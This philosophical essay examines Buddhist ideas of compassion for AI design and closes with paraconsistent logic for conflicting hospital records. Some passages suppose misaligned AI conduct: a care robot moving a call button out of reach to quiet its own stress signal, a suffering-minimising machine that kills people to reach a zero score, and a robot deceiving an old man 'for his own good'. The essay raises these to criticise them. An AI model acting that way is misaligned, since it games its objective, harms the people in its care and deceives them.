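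Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, works from two Buddhist norms, non-harm and self-cultivation. In the podcast interview *Soraj Hongladarom on Machine Enlightenment* (The Good Robot, 2022), he explains why people need to aim for enlightenment with machines. Non-harm is easier to apply to a product, because testers can look for people it injures. Self-cultivation, the gradual training of one's own character, has no clear standard for passing, and it applies to the people who build a system whether or not the system can cultivate anything.

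### Care and the reach of intelligence

Hughes and Hongladarom treat compassion as something a capable machine ought to have. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, go further and argue that care drives intelligence. They define stress as the gap between the current state of things and the best state for an agent, and offer the word as a translation of the Sanskrit *duḥkha*, usually rendered as "suffering". They define care as concern to relieve stress, and intelligence as the degree of an agent's capacity to identify stress and seek relief from it.

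They then draw a boundary in space and time around the largest goals an agent can pursue. They call this its care light cone, after the diagrams in which physicists mark the events a given event can affect. A bacterium's cone includes nearby sugar. A dog's is larger, but a dog probably can't care about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months. People can work toward goals they won't live to see. A separate physical light cone marks the states an agent can reach. The two can differ. For example, a chess player can want a checkmate that requires rooks she has already lost.

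A simple agent has sensors that face inwards and acts to keep its own states within bounds. If its sensors also take in the states of others, the same loop can start to correct those too. The paper's model for this is living tissue. Cells joined by channels called gap junctions pass molecules straight into one another, so a cell that receives a calcium signal of injury can't distinguish its own injury from a neighbour's. Such cells cooperate because the self each one serves has grown, not because they have become less selfish. The wider an agent's care, the more it has to measure, model and change, which by the paper's definitions makes it more intelligent.

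The bodhisattva vow to help all beings everywhere, for as long as it takes, is the limiting case. A person who sincerely makes the vow thereby extends their care cone to infinity, while their physical cone stays the size of a human being's. Doctor and colleagues conclude that unlimited care makes unlimited intelligence possible, and they recommend the vow as a practical design principle.

A chess program is an awkward case for them. It can beat any human player, but its goals don't extend beyond the board. They could call it unintelligent because its cone of concern is tiny, but they also describe intelligence as competence in reaching a goal, in some problem space, despite changing circumstances. By that standard the program is superb. The scope of an agent's goals and its skill in pursuing them are different quantities, and the argument moves from one to the other. The philosopher Nick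 Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal.

The authors consider some capable villains, including a tyrant who vows to subjugate everyone in time and space for his own pleasure. They reply that personal wants are limited and rather predictable, so the tyrant's sphere of concern is narrower than it looks. This is a fair point about his ends, but he would need to anticipate every revolt, which would require understanding his subjects about as well as a benefactor would.

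Māra, the Buddhist tempter, is a harder case because he wants nothing for himself and attends to every being in order to prevent its awakening. The authors answer that he only wants to preserve the status quo, which takes less measuring and modifying than transforming it. But if a bodhisattva is working to awaken those beings, Māra has to detect and counter each attempt, which is not obviously easier.

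Wider care also doesn't necessarily bring greater ability. Doctor and colleagues accept that someone who takes the bodhisattva vow in a ceremony is unlikely to notice any change in what they can do. Similarly, a child who wishes that nobody anywhere were ill has a very large care cone but can't treat even a minor illness.

These cases are still consistent with a weaker claim, that an agent that cares about more has more problems to work on and more reason to learn, so its abilities may grow faster. Thomas Doctor makes roughly this claim in Buddhistdoor Global's *Building Bodhisattvas*, where he says that a system that seeks out stress grows in intelligence, one that maintains the status quo stays level, and one that avoids stress declines. A researcher could test this by training two groups of agents the same way, except that one is also rewarded when others do well, and then giving both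 the same unfamiliar problems. But Doctor adds that ignoring stress is itself a form of caring about it, which makes such a test harder to interpret because it is then difficult to say what an uncaring agent would look like.

The vow also creates a problem within the framework. Doctor and colleagues write that goals cease to exist if the care cone shrinks to a point or extends over the whole space of possible states. The second condition seems to describe the bodhisattva. An agent that favoured every possible state would have no reason to bring about one instead of another. To act at all, the bodhisattva has to care about all beings while strongly preferring some outcomes for them, and the size of the cone doesn't determine which outcomes to prefer.

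Doctor and colleagues do suggest a mechanism in which one system signals its stress to another, which acts until the signal subsides. They think such protocols could be a foundation for artificial "Bodhisattva agents". Suppose the old man has a call button, and the robot's own stress rises whenever he presses it. The robot can lower its stress by coming to help, but also by moving the button out of his reach. Tissue is no safer a model, because a body discards millions of its own cells for the good of the whole, and the old man presumably doesn't want to be an expendable part of a larger self.

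### From preventing harm to supporting flourishing

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who come from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that most of this work is negative, in that it stops systems from doing bad things. They compare alignment today to psychology before the field studied well-being, when psychologists knew much more about illness than about a good life. They want systems that remain safe and cooperative and also actively support human and ecological flourishing.

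Some proponents of positive alignment picture a system's possible behaviour as a landscape. Manipulation, flattery and other failures are basins into which the system can fall, and safety rules are ridges that keep it out. A system that stays behind the ridges may still behave in ways that are safe but not beneficial. Positive alignment would add basins that draw the system towards stable patterns of behaviour that benefit people. One practical reason for adding them is that a system with a positive aim might do better in cases that no list of harms covers.

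In Buddhist terms, the proposal adds mettā (loving-kindness) to karuṇā (compassion). Laukkonen and colleagues list the work of Doctor's group under "contemplative alignment", and some of the same researchers have tried to express boundless care as an equation. But their framework is not Buddhist. They sort theories of well-being into those based on pleasure, satisfied desires, a list of objective goods and the exercise of human excellences, and decline to choose among them. They note that Buddhist traditions treat flourishing as liberation from craving and misperception rather than as a store of good experiences.

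A research agenda can reasonably leave open which theory of flourishing to use, but someone building a robot has to pick one. Laukkonen and colleagues note that widespread non-attachment to material things might hold back economic progress. If the old man says he is giving away his furniture, the robot should congratulate him under one theory and call his daughter under another. In their view, he should direct his own flourishing, so the robot should find out what he is trying to do. They also admit that most existing tests of flourishing consist of single questions and answers, and they call for longer studies that could show whether a system helps people grow or makes them dependent on it.

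### Suffering without an owner

Neither framework explains why anyone should care about a stranger's pain as much as their own. The best-known Buddhist argument for doing so is in chapter 8 of Śāntideva's *Bodhicaryāvatāra*. He seems to be addressing a fellow Buddhist who already denies that there is a self but doesn't see why this should make him an altruist.

Verse 101, in the translation given by Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.101*, compares what people call "myself" to a line of ants or a marching army. An army is nothing over and above its soldiers. The argument, which runs over three verses, goes roughly as follows:

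1. A person is a collection of parts and momentary events, and a collection is not a further real thing.
2. So there is nobody to whom a suffering really belongs.
3. I therefore can't favour the relief of one suffering on the ground that it is mine.
4. Everyone agrees that suffering should be prevented.
5. So all suffering should be prevented, wherever it occurs, or none should.

Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism (not the Damien Williams who proposed the enlightened machine), thinks this proves too much. His objection relies on a Buddhist distinction between ultimate and conventional truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntideva*, what exists ultimately has a robustly objective existence, while what exists conventionally, such as a chariot or a person, depends on how people conceptualise the world.

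Williams, quoted in Harris (2011), *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, argues that if persons exist conventionally, I can still distinguish myself from someone else, which is enough for me to put myself first. To block this, Śāntideva would have to deny that persons exist even conventionally, but then there would be nobody to suffer, be helped or take a vow. Williams concludes that Śāntideva's argument destroys the bodhisattva path it was meant to support.

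One reply, which Harris takes from Barbra Clayton, is that Śāntideva's argument resembles an argument against discrimination. An employer can tell men from women, but that doesn't justify paying them differently. Likewise, I can tell myself from Archibald and still lack a good reason to prefer my own relief to his. If my future self were truly identical with me, that might be a reason, but the identity is only a convention.

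Mark Siderits, who reviewed Williams's book in *The Reality of Altruism* (Siderits, 2000), offers a different defence. As Harris describes it, Śāntideva borrows the view of an older Buddhist school that persons are fictions but momentary pains are ultimately real, so pain is real even if the person who suffers it is not. But Śāntideva belonged to the Madhyamaka school, which holds that pains have no more intrinsic nature than persons do, so he would be arguing from his opponent's premises rather than his own.

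In *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, Wetlesen (2002) questions Williams's assumption that a conventional person must be a separate individual. On Harris's account, Wetlesen thinks Śāntideva's conventional self can include other people. This would make altruism a wider form of self-concern, much like the cooperation of cells that Doctor and colleagues describe. Harris finds little sign of this view in these verses.

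Harris himself thinks the argument fails, for a reason adapted from Williams. If the ordinary continuity between me and my future self gives me a reason to care about him, it also gives me a reason to care more about him than about you. If that continuity gives me no reason to care, I may ask why I should care about anyone's future, including my own. Śāntideva's appeal to universal agreement doesn't help, because belief in lasting selves may be the only reason people agree that pain should be prevented. So denying the self could lead to apathy as easily as to altruism.

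Harris (2018) returns to the problem through Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who also argued that persons are not separately existing things. Susan Wolf objected that nothing about how to live follows from Parfit's view. Harris thinks her objection probably works against Parfit, but that Buddhists can answer it by adding their claims about impermanence and suffering. Their answer relies heavily on those added claims, so a designer couldn't expect compassion to follow from the denial of the self alone.

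Śāntideva may not have written the verses. Garfield, Jenkins and Priest (2014) report that an anonymous editor appears to have later added all the passages on ownerless suffering to a shorter poem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Śāntideva probably made the additions himself, though another author is possible. Garfield and colleagues add that the poem had important ritual uses, and Harris suggests that the verses may be meditation exercises rather than an argument. The difference matters for machines because a valid argument ought to hold for any reasoner, while any effect an exercise has is on the person who practises it.

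Śāntideva is trying to talk a selfish creature out of its selfishness, but a machine will weigh everybody's suffering equally if its makers give it that objective. They could build such a machine even if his argument fails, but they would then have no reason to give the old man when he asks why his own robot counts him as one among eight billion.

### Three readings of Buddhist ethics

Even instructing an agent to weigh everyone's suffering equally means taking a side in a scholarly dispute. Charles Goodman interprets Buddhist ethics, especially Śāntideva's, as a form of consequentialism, the view that an action should be judged by its results. The vow to stay until the world's suffering is gone fits this reading, since it sounds like a target. Damien Keown compares Buddhist ethics with Aristotle's. He reads compassion as a virtue that is part of what makes up an awakened life, and a kind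 act as good because it expresses that virtue. Jay Garfield thinks both comparisons miss the point because Buddhist ethics is mainly about changing how a person experiences the world, which then leads to better conduct.

Suppose the old man, confused one evening, asks the robot when his wife, who died six years ago, will be home. A consequentialist objective scores each possible answer by the distress and comfort it will probably cause, and "soon" may well score highest. A robot trained on Keown's reading would imitate an honest and kind person. It might ask him to tell it about her, and its trainers would judge the quality of that response even if he cried. For Garfield, the important thing is whether the robot, before it speaks, registers the question as grief or as a question about her schedule, so its makers would have to train what it notices.

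These designs may behave the same way most of the time, but they differ in what counts as a mistake, and so in what a tester should look for. A system that maximises a total can neglect whatever the total leaves out, while one trained to respond like a kind person can sound kind without helping. A robot that doesn't notice grief would be the hardest for a tester to catch, because all its answers might be correct.

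### A machine that minimises suffering

Compassion as the relief of suffering looks like the easiest version to write down. Graves and Compson, in *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being*, count it as an advantage of compassionate AI that the relief of suffering becomes explicit instead of being pursued through a proxy. The most explicit objective would tell the machine to make total suffering as small as possible:

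S = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

Suppose a machine is instructed to minimize total suffering, S = Σsᵢ, where sᵢ is the suffering of person i and the sum covers everyone alive. Since no one's suffering can fall below zero, the best possible score is S = 0. Medicine and kindness will probably never achieve that, but S would also be zero if nobody were alive. R. N. Smart raised this objection in 1958 against Karl Popper's suggestion that governments should aim to reduce suffering instead of increasing happiness. Smart's example was a hypothetical ruler, but the aim is more worrying in a machine, which might carry out the instruction literally.

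Doctor and colleagues define stress as the gap between an agent's state and its best state, so a system could relieve stress by removing the agent or shrinking its desires. They see this danger and ask whether one should try to dissolve goals. They reply that this would dissolve the self, and prefer to enlarge goals so that they improve the lives of others. But their definition of care as concern for stress relief doesn't include that preference, so an engineer who implemented only the definition would leave it out.

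Traditional Buddhists believe in rebirth, so in their view killing everyone would only move the suffering elsewhere. The killer would also break the first precept, which forbids taking life. Most engineers can't use this answer, and a designer who adopts Buddhist compassion without the cosmology removes one of the reasons a compassionate agent would have not to kill.

Adding mettā helps to a degree, because happiness then counts as well as suffering. Suppose three people have happiness levels of 5, 4 and 2 and suffering levels of 3, 1 and 0. Good medicine would reduce the first person's suffering to 1 and the second's to 0.

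| World | Suffering alone (lower is better) | Happiness minus suffering | Happiness minus 3 × suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it is | 4 | 7 | −1 |
| After good medicine | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Nobody left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the sum includes happiness, the empty world scores lower than the other two. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness and no medicine is available, the empty world scores higher than the world as it is. A machine that could choose whom to remove would then remove only the first person, who scores 5 − 9 = −4, and raise the total from −1 to 3. Many people think that agony counts for more than pleasure of the same size, but mettā doesn't supply this weight either.

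Mettā is a wish that a particular being be happy, and the trouble comes from treating it as a quantity to add up. Killing the sick man doesn't fulfil the wish, because afterwards he isn't happy. A machine that had to be able to hold this wish for each individual it affected would have a reason against killing that no total could outweigh. But this solution requires sufferers to have separate identities, and Śāntideva's verses were meant to stop anyone from giving weight to whose suffering it is. A designer who uses the argument that suffering has no owner to justify impartiality, and also uses wishes for individuals to make the machine safe, has to explain how the two fit together.

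Equanimity includes both impartial regard and the ability to let things be. Impartial regard doesn't rule out extinction, which treats everybody alike. The ability to let things be, which Buddhaghosa illustrates with a mother whose son is managing his own affairs, helps more. A machine with something like this ability would tolerate some suffering and stop intervening once the total fell below a threshold, instead of trying to reduce it to zero. Yet an empty world also falls below the threshold, so the designer would still have to forbid the machine to reach it that way. In practice, a plain rule against killing, such as the first Buddhist precept, would do more for safety than either attitude. The requirement in *Positive Alignment* that systems remain safe and cooperative serves a similar purpose.

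### One dose and two patients

Damien Williams hoped for machines that look for outcomes in which everyone wins. Such an outcome is hard to find when two patients will each die without a certain medicine and there is only one dose. A machine that takes the conflict as given will rank the patients, while one that looks for a way to save both will first check whether half a dose would be enough, whether the other hospital has a spare, and whether one patient could wait until morning. These checks would resolve some apparent dilemmas.

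Suppose a machine must allocate a single dose of medicine between two patients. Half a dose saves nobody, and no more is coming. The first patient has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with the medicine and the second a 50 per cent chance. Giving the dose to the first patient saves 0.9 lives on average. Tossing a coin saves 0.7 but gives each patient the same chance of receiving it. A machine with a consequentialist objective would give the dose to the first patient, while one designed to treat impartiality as equal chances would toss the coin.

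The Buddhist material doesn't settle the matter. Doctor says in his Buddhistdoor feature that an AI modelled on the bodhisattva would act without giving ultimate priority to particular beings. This rules out favouritism but doesn't determine how to choose between two impartial procedures. Denying the self doesn't help either, because then neither death belongs to anyone. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that when values are in fundamental opposition, designing an AI becomes "an inescapable exercise in normative choice". They extend the point to conflicts between rich and poor populations and between people and other animals, where the stakes are higher and more individuals are affected.

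The claim that everyone can win holds mostly for the machine's attitude and what it does next. Buddhaghosa's monk could find nobody among the four whom he would hand over to the bandits, and the machine could similarly go on wishing both patients well after giving the dose to one of them. It would then tell the other patient the truth, ease his pain and stay with him. But that patient is dying and has still lost, so the system would be lying if it told him that everyone had won.

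If the second patient is the old man, and the robot holding the dose has looked after him for years, his daughter will expect it to give him the medicine, as she would. Most ordinary care is partial in this way. Buddhaghosa even uses a mother's love for her own sons to explain attitudes that should extend to everybody, and Doctor and colleagues describe a bodhisattva who cares for all beings as intensely as people usually care only for themselves.

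An impartial objective can allow for some partiality. Harris points out that an altruist might often attend to his own suffering first, simply because he is well placed to relieve it. Similarly, the robot should look after the old man because it is already in his house and can find his glasses. But then it stays with him only because that is efficient. If ten people down the road needed it more, it ought to leave, and a man who knew that might not think it cared about him.

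The designer could instead give the robot a role, like a nurse's, with special duties to one patient and limits on what it may do to others for his sake. Paul Williams's objection allows this. Conventional differences between people are enough to support partiality, and being someone's nurse is a better reason to favor that person than being oneself is to favor oneself. But the robot's care would no longer be boundless, and a hospital full of such robots would need another procedure for deciding who gets the dose.

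### Helping people against their wishes

A compassionate machine that knows a great deal will sometimes think it knows better than the people it is helping. The bodhisattva ideal strengthens this tendency, because the vow includes a commitment to seek omniscience in order to meet everyone's needs. The *Lotus Sūtra*, one of the most influential Mahāyāna scriptures, contains a famous story that supports deceiving people for their own good. A father sees that his house is on fire, but his children are absorbed in their games and ignore his warnings. He promises them toy carts waiting outside, and they run out to safety. The promised carts do not exist, but he then gives the children finer ones, and according to the text, he did not lie. A robot trained on this story might conclude that it may deceive people for their own good, for example by hiding a pill in someone's soup.

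The story depends on the fire being real, the children being children and the father being right. Laukkonen and colleagues worry about systems for which none of this can be assumed. They observe that people's preferences often diverge from their well-being. Users may prefer flattery to truth, for example, so obeying them isn't enough. They also warn that steering people towards the values of a system's makers can be passed off as benevolence. Their solution is to look at who authorised the help. A person may ask a system to hold them to their own long-term goals, as a client relies on a lawyer's judgement while keeping the final decision. They call this "scaffolded autonomy" and contrast it with a system that sets people's goals for them.

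This gives a fairly clear answer in an easy case. If the old man said on Monday, "Don't let me skip my pills, however much I grumble," the robot may remind him on Tuesday and argue with him when he refuses. If he never said that, it may offer the pill and explain why the doctor prescribed it. In both cases, it does not have his consent to put the pill in his soup.

The right course is less clear if on Tuesday he says he has changed his mind and means it. The usual defence of holding him to Monday's instruction is that he is the same man and that the instruction expressed his deeper wishes. Buddhist premises weaken this defence, because on Harris's reading the identity between a present and a future self is only a convention. If a person has no special authority over strangers, and his future self is ultimately not him, then it is not obvious that his Monday self may bind his Tuesday self.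 A Buddhist could reply that promises and consent have always rested on conventions. That is a good reply, but it again gives weight to the everyday self that the argument for impartial concern was meant to discount.

Buddhism has its own reason for caution about doing good to people. The path is supposed to end suffering by ending craving, and a machine could try to produce the same result from outside by gradually training the old man to want less. His measured distress would fall, but on the traditional account a person's craving ends because they have seen something about the self, which no one else can see for them. A machine could teach him to meditate if he asked. If he preferred to go on wanting his dinner, his wife and his old job back, Laukkonen and colleagues would leave the decision with him, although they concede that there is no purely technical way to decide when a system may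 resist what a person says they want.

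## Logic that tolerates contradiction

Damien Williams wants programmers to build contradiction into a compassionate machine, but ordinary computers also have to handle it. A computer that takes information from many people will sometimes receive two claims that can't both be true, and it must keep reasoning without drawing absurd conclusions from them.

Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital with a serious chest infection, and the doctor wants to know whether she can have penicillin. Her family doctor recorded that she is allergic to it, but a clinic later recorded that she isn't. The hospital's computer has copied both entries, and nobody has noticed the conflict.

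### How one contradiction spreads

In classical logic, the standard logic of modern mathematics, these two entries are enough to prove that half a kilogram of penicillin is a safe dose for her. Let a stand for "she is allergic to penicillin" and d for "half a kilogram is a safe dose". The proof takes three lines:

1. a and not-a (the two entries).
2. a or d (from a, because an "or" claim needs only one true side).
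3. d (from line 2 and not-a, by elimination).

The same proof works if d is "a milligram would kill her". Logicians call the rule that every statement follows from a contradiction *explosion*. A logic is *paraconsistent* if explosion fails in it. A program that approved doses by looking for a classical proof of their safety would approve any dose for this patient.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996, last revised April 2026) credits the argument for explosion to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician. Nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed explosion, and it became orthodox only when logic became mathematical in the late nineteenth century.

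Deleting one of the entries would solve the problem if somebody found them, but some conflicts are hard to spot. The clinic might have recorded only that she took amoxicillin without a reaction. The contradiction would then appear only when the computer combined that record with the premises that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin and that an allergic patient would have reacted. No general procedure can find every contradiction in a large body of information, so even a hospital that cleans its data has a reason to want a logic that doesn't explode.

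### Four values instead of two

In 1977 the American philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed that a question-answering computer should reason with four values. He drew on earlier work by the logician J. Michael Dunn. The values describe what the computer's sources have told it, which may differ from how things are:

- True (T): at least one source has affirmed the claim and none has denied it.
- False (F): at least one source has denied it and none has affirmed it.
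- Both (B): some source has affirmed it and some source has denied it.
- Neither (N): no source has said anything about it.

The patient's allergy has the value B. Her weight is missing from the files, so "she weighs more than seventy kilos" has the value N.

To deny a claim is to affirm its negation, so "not" swaps T and F and leaves the other two values alone:

| p | not-p |
|---|---|
| T | F |
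| B | B |
| N | N |
| F | T |

The computer has grounds for "p and q" if it has grounds for both parts, and grounds against it if it has grounds against either. For "p or q", grounds for either part are enough in favour, while grounds against it require grounds against both. These two rules fill in the remaining tables, with p down the side and q along the top:

| p and q | T | B | N | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
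| **T** | T | B | N | F |
| **B** | B | B | F | F |
| **N** | N | F | N | F |
| **F** | F | F | F | F |

| p or q | T | B | N | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | T | T | T | T |
| **B** | T | B | T | B |
| **N** | T | T | N | N |
| **F** | T | B | N | F |

The strangest entry makes "B and N" false. For example, the computer has grounds against the claim "she is allergic and weighs more than seventy kilos", because the clinic denied the allergy. It has no grounds for the whole claim, because nobody has recorded her weight.

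T and B count as acceptable values (logicians say "designated"), because in both cases somebody has affirmed the claim. An inference is valid if it never leads from acceptable premises to an unacceptable conclusion. Suppose the pharmacist has recorded that half a kilogram is not a safe dose, so that d is F. Then a, not-a, and "a or d" are all B, which is acceptable, but d is not, so the proof fails at its last line.

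The conflict now affects only claims that depend on the allergy. If the computer has been told that the patient is forty-one and that her kidneys are healthy, it still assigns T to the claim that both are true. It assigns B to "She is forty-one and allergic", which correctly marks that claim as contested.

If T were the only acceptable value, a and not-a could never both be acceptable. There would then be no case in which both were acceptable and d wasn't, so explosion would again be valid by the definition of validity.

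Four truth values aren't always enough either. Suppose a central computer receives reports from several of Belnap's computers, one of which reports T for the allergy while another reports B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* explains that reducing this pair to B loses information. The central computer needs sixteen values, one for each possible set of the original four.

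### What the hospital gives up

Line 3 of the proof used elimination, which people use all the time. Someone who knows her keys are in her coat or her bag, and finds they aren't in her coat, looks in her bag. But elimination can't be a general rule in the four-valued logic. Suppose p is both true and false (B) and q is only false. Then "p or q" and not-p each have the value B, so both premises are acceptable, but the conclusion, q, isn't.

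In the hospital example, p is again the claim that the patient is allergic to penicillin. She had a rash last spring, and a nurse noted that either she is allergic to penicillin or her washing powder caused the rash. A doctor who had seen only the clinic's entry would rule out the allergy and blame the washing powder. The computer can't draw that conclusion, because the family doctor's entry already makes the nurse's claim acceptable, whether or not the washing powder caused the rash.

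The loss can also disable rules. Suppose the hospital requires that if a patient is allergic to penicillin, she gets another antibiotic. Logicians often read "if p then q" as "not-p or q". When "she is allergic" has the value B, the rule is acceptable even if "she gets another antibiotic" is F. The computer therefore can't derive that she gets one, so the safety rule fails in a case where it is badly needed. Some other paraconsistent logics repair this by giving "if" a stronger meaning of its own. A programmer could also store the rule as an instruction to add "she gets another antibiotic" whenever "she is allergic" is acceptable.

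Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered in Belgium, allow elimination until a contradiction turns up. Suppose the computer starts from the family doctor's entry that the patient is allergic and a note that either she isn't allergic or she needs another antibiotic. It concludes that she needs another antibiotic. Later it works out from the clinic's notes that she finished a course of amoxicillin without a reaction, and so isn't allergic. This contradicts the doctor's entry, so the computer withdraws its conclusion about the antibiotic, which assumed there was no contradiction about the allergy. Adaptive logics recover much of ordinary reasoning, but they treat cautious and reckless conclusions alike when withdrawing them.

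The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski, who developed the first formal paraconsistent logic in 1948, kept the sources apart instead. In his system, a claim holds if some participant in a discussion asserts it. "She is allergic" and "she is not allergic" both hold, but "she is allergic and she is not" doesn't, because no single doctor believes it. The same restriction affects claims that don't conflict. If the family doctor recorded her weight and the clinic recorded her kidney function, the computer can't simply join the two to work out a dose. Jaśkowski later defined a special kind of "and" that can join claims from different people.

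### Deciding what to give her

None of these logics settles whether the patient should have penicillin. Under the same logic, the hospital might adopt the rule "give penicillin if 'she is not allergic' is acceptable" or the rule "withhold penicillin if 'she is allergic' is acceptable". When "she is allergic" has the value B, both conditions hold, and the two rules require opposite actions.

A separate rule for action could assign a response to each value:

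| "She is allergic to penicillin" | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| T | Gives another antibiotic |
| F | Gives penicillin |
| B | Gives another antibiotic and orders an allergy test |
| N | Asks her |

Whether this is sensible depends on facts that the four values leave out. Suppose that penicillin is worth 10 if she isn't allergic and −100 if she is, while the other antibiotic is worth 8 either way. If p is now the probability that she is allergic, penicillin is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p, which is more than 8 only if p is below about 1.8 per cent. The value B doesn't supply p, because it is the same whether the family doctor wrote down a mother's memory of a childhood rash or watched the patient stop breathing. It is also the same when fifty entries contradict one.

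The answer changes again if the hospital has no other antibiotic and the infection is likely to kill her, because a cautious default that withholds the drug whenever the entries conflict could be the most dangerous option. The four-valued logic still helps by distinguishing "the sources disagree" from "nobody knows", which a doctor may want to investigate differently.

### Records, duties and paradoxes

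The word "contradiction" covers several problems that need different tools. The two entries are conflicting data, and a paraconsistent logic lets the computer keep working while both remain in the file, but somebody should eventually find out which is wrong. Belief revision is the study of how to change beliefs rationally when new evidence arrives, such as a negative allergy test. The standard theory of belief revision uses classical logic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this against it because people may rationally hold inconsistent beliefs.

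Its example is an author who believes every claim in a carefully researched book but also knows that no long book is free of errors. A hospital with 10,000 independent entries, each 99.9 per cent likely to be right, is in the same position, because the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 22,000. The staff have good reason to rely on each entry and also to believe that some are false. They can't make these beliefs consistent by correcting entries until they know which ones are false.

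Some apparent conflicts come from rules with exceptions. *An Approach to Human-level Commonsense Reasoning* retells Marvin Minsky's example of someone who hears that Tweety is a bird, reasonably concludes that Tweety can fly, and drops the conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Defeasible logic handles this kind of reasoning, in which further information can defeat a conclusion that was reasonable before. The hospital could use it to let a recent allergy test override an old note. The hospital would then have a definite answer, F, instead of the B it would get from the four-valued logic alone.

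Conflicting duties are different because they can arise even when everybody agrees on the facts. Suppose an allergy test has shown that the patient can have penicillin, and she understands this but refuses it. Her doctor has a duty to treat the infection and a duty to respect her refusal. "She ought to have the drug" and "she ought not to have the drug" don't strictly contradict each other. The contradictory of the first is "it is not the case that she ought to have the drug", which leaves open that she may go without it.

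Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, makes this distinction precise. Its standard version assumes that obligations never conflict. Under that assumption, the doctor's two duties do produce a contradiction, from which it follows in classical logic that every action is a duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* lists moral dilemmas among the applications of paraconsistent logic, which could block that derivation. But it wouldn't determine which duty takes priority. The hospital needs a defeasible rule for that, such as "treat infections unless a competent patient refuses", and an ethical argument for the exception.

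Dialetheism is the view that some contradictions are true. Graham Priest and Richard Routley coined the word in 1981, and their favourite evidence is the liar sentence, "This sentence is false." If it is true, then what it states is the case, so it is false. If it is false, then what it states is the case, so it is true. Dialetheists accept that it is both. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so they need a paraconsistent logic, in which it does not.

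Using a paraconsistent logic doesn't require believing that some contradictions are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998) lists four grades of commitment to paraconsistency, and only the last includes that belief. The mildest only rejects explosion. A hospital that uses Belnap's logic to handle conflicting allergy records needs only the mildest grade, since its staff can all agree that the patient either is allergic or isn't, and that one of the entries is mistaken.

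The same entry describes a case involving both duties and a possible true contradiction. One law recognises a marriage by a ship's captain only if the ship stays in open water throughout the ceremony. Another recognises it if the ceremony began in open water and ended in port. A man married in the second way may be both married and not married. Legal systems can often choose between conflicting laws, for example by preferring the newer one, but these two might have equal rank and the same date. A dialetheist can accept both conclusions, but an official who has to decide whether the man may inherit his wife's house still needs a rule for what to do.

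### The four corners and the dispute over Nāgārjuna

Indian philosophers had a scheme much like Belnap's some two thousand years earlier. In the *catuṣkoṭi*, or "four corners", a claim may be true, false, both or neither. The resemblance is easy to overrate, though, because Belnap's B means only that the hospital's computer has received both answers. On its most natural reading, the "both" of the catuṣkoṭi would mean that the patient is allergic and also isn't.

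In their Cambodian collection, *Buddhist Mind for AI Machines* (2025), Chhem, Cheab and their co-editors present the catuṣkoṭi as a resource for engineers and propose that it can help people engage with the limits of the binary reasoning behind much of computing. But binary hardware can store all four values in two bits, one recording whether anybody has affirmed a claim and the other whether anybody has denied it. Engineers who want a machine to report conflict or ignorance can already use this logic without accepting any Buddhist claims about reality.

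The Indian philosopher Nāgārjuna used the four corners in two ways. In one verse he states that everything is real, not real, both and neither, and that this is the Buddha's teaching. Elsewhere he rejects all four, as when he denies that things arise from themselves, from other things, from both or from no cause. This rejection doesn't fit Belnap's tables, in which every claim has exactly one of the four values. Some Indian logicians added a fifth possibility, "none of these", and Priest has developed a version of the four-valued logic with an extra value that he calls emptiness. Logicians have since shown that the same kind of logic can also describe a faulty computer that can't retrieve the value of a sentence.

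Priest, Jay Garfield and Yasuo Deguchi think Nāgārjuna accepted true contradictions and should be read literally. Their best evidence is his doctrine of emptiness. Mark Siderits's well-known summary of it is "The ultimate truth is that there is no ultimate truth." An ultimate truth would describe how things are in themselves, independently of how people conceive of them. If everything is empty of any fixed essence, things are no particular way in themselves, so there are no ultimate truths. But emptiness seems to be how things ultimately are, so the claim that everything is empty would itself be an ultimate truth.

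Tom Tillemans, a scholar of Indian and Tibetan Buddhist thought, is among those who resist this dialetheist reading. Richard H. Jones argues that Nāgārjuna states his views on emptiness, language and the two truths clearly, and that they can all be expressed without paradox. He thinks the dialetheists have shown only that a modern philosopher can restate those views as paradoxes, and he argues that these restatements undercut Nāgārjuna's arguments.

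A reader can interpret Nāgārjuna as consistent by qualifying each half of an apparent contradiction, which philosophers call parameterisation. An elephant is big for a land animal but not compared with a planet, so it can be "big and not big" without contradiction. Similarly, everything may be real conventionally, as chariots and people are, but not ultimately. The hospital should also try this first, since "allergic" may mean "got a rash as a child" in the family doctor's entry and "reacts to the drug now" in the clinic's.

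The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dialetheism warns that a reader can often remove a contradiction this way whether or not the author intended it, so each case needs its own support. Nāgārjuna's method of argument gives some support for doing so in his case. He draws out a view's consequences and rejects the view if they are absurd, as in the argument about fire and fuel. This method depends on opponents refusing to accept absurd results. If he had tolerated contradictions, an opponent could have accepted one and kept the view. Dialetheists can answer that they accept only a few contradictions, so most absurdities still count against a view. They would then have to explain why Nāgārjuna never says which contradictions are acceptable.

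The summary about ultimate truth also goes further than the claim that emptiness is itself empty. That claim means only that emptiness, like everything else, depends on other things, which involves no contradiction. The paradox arises with the added premise that emptiness is an ultimate truth about things, which a consistent reader will reject. Jones's reading therefore requires less support from the text, although the verses are terse enough to allow either reading.

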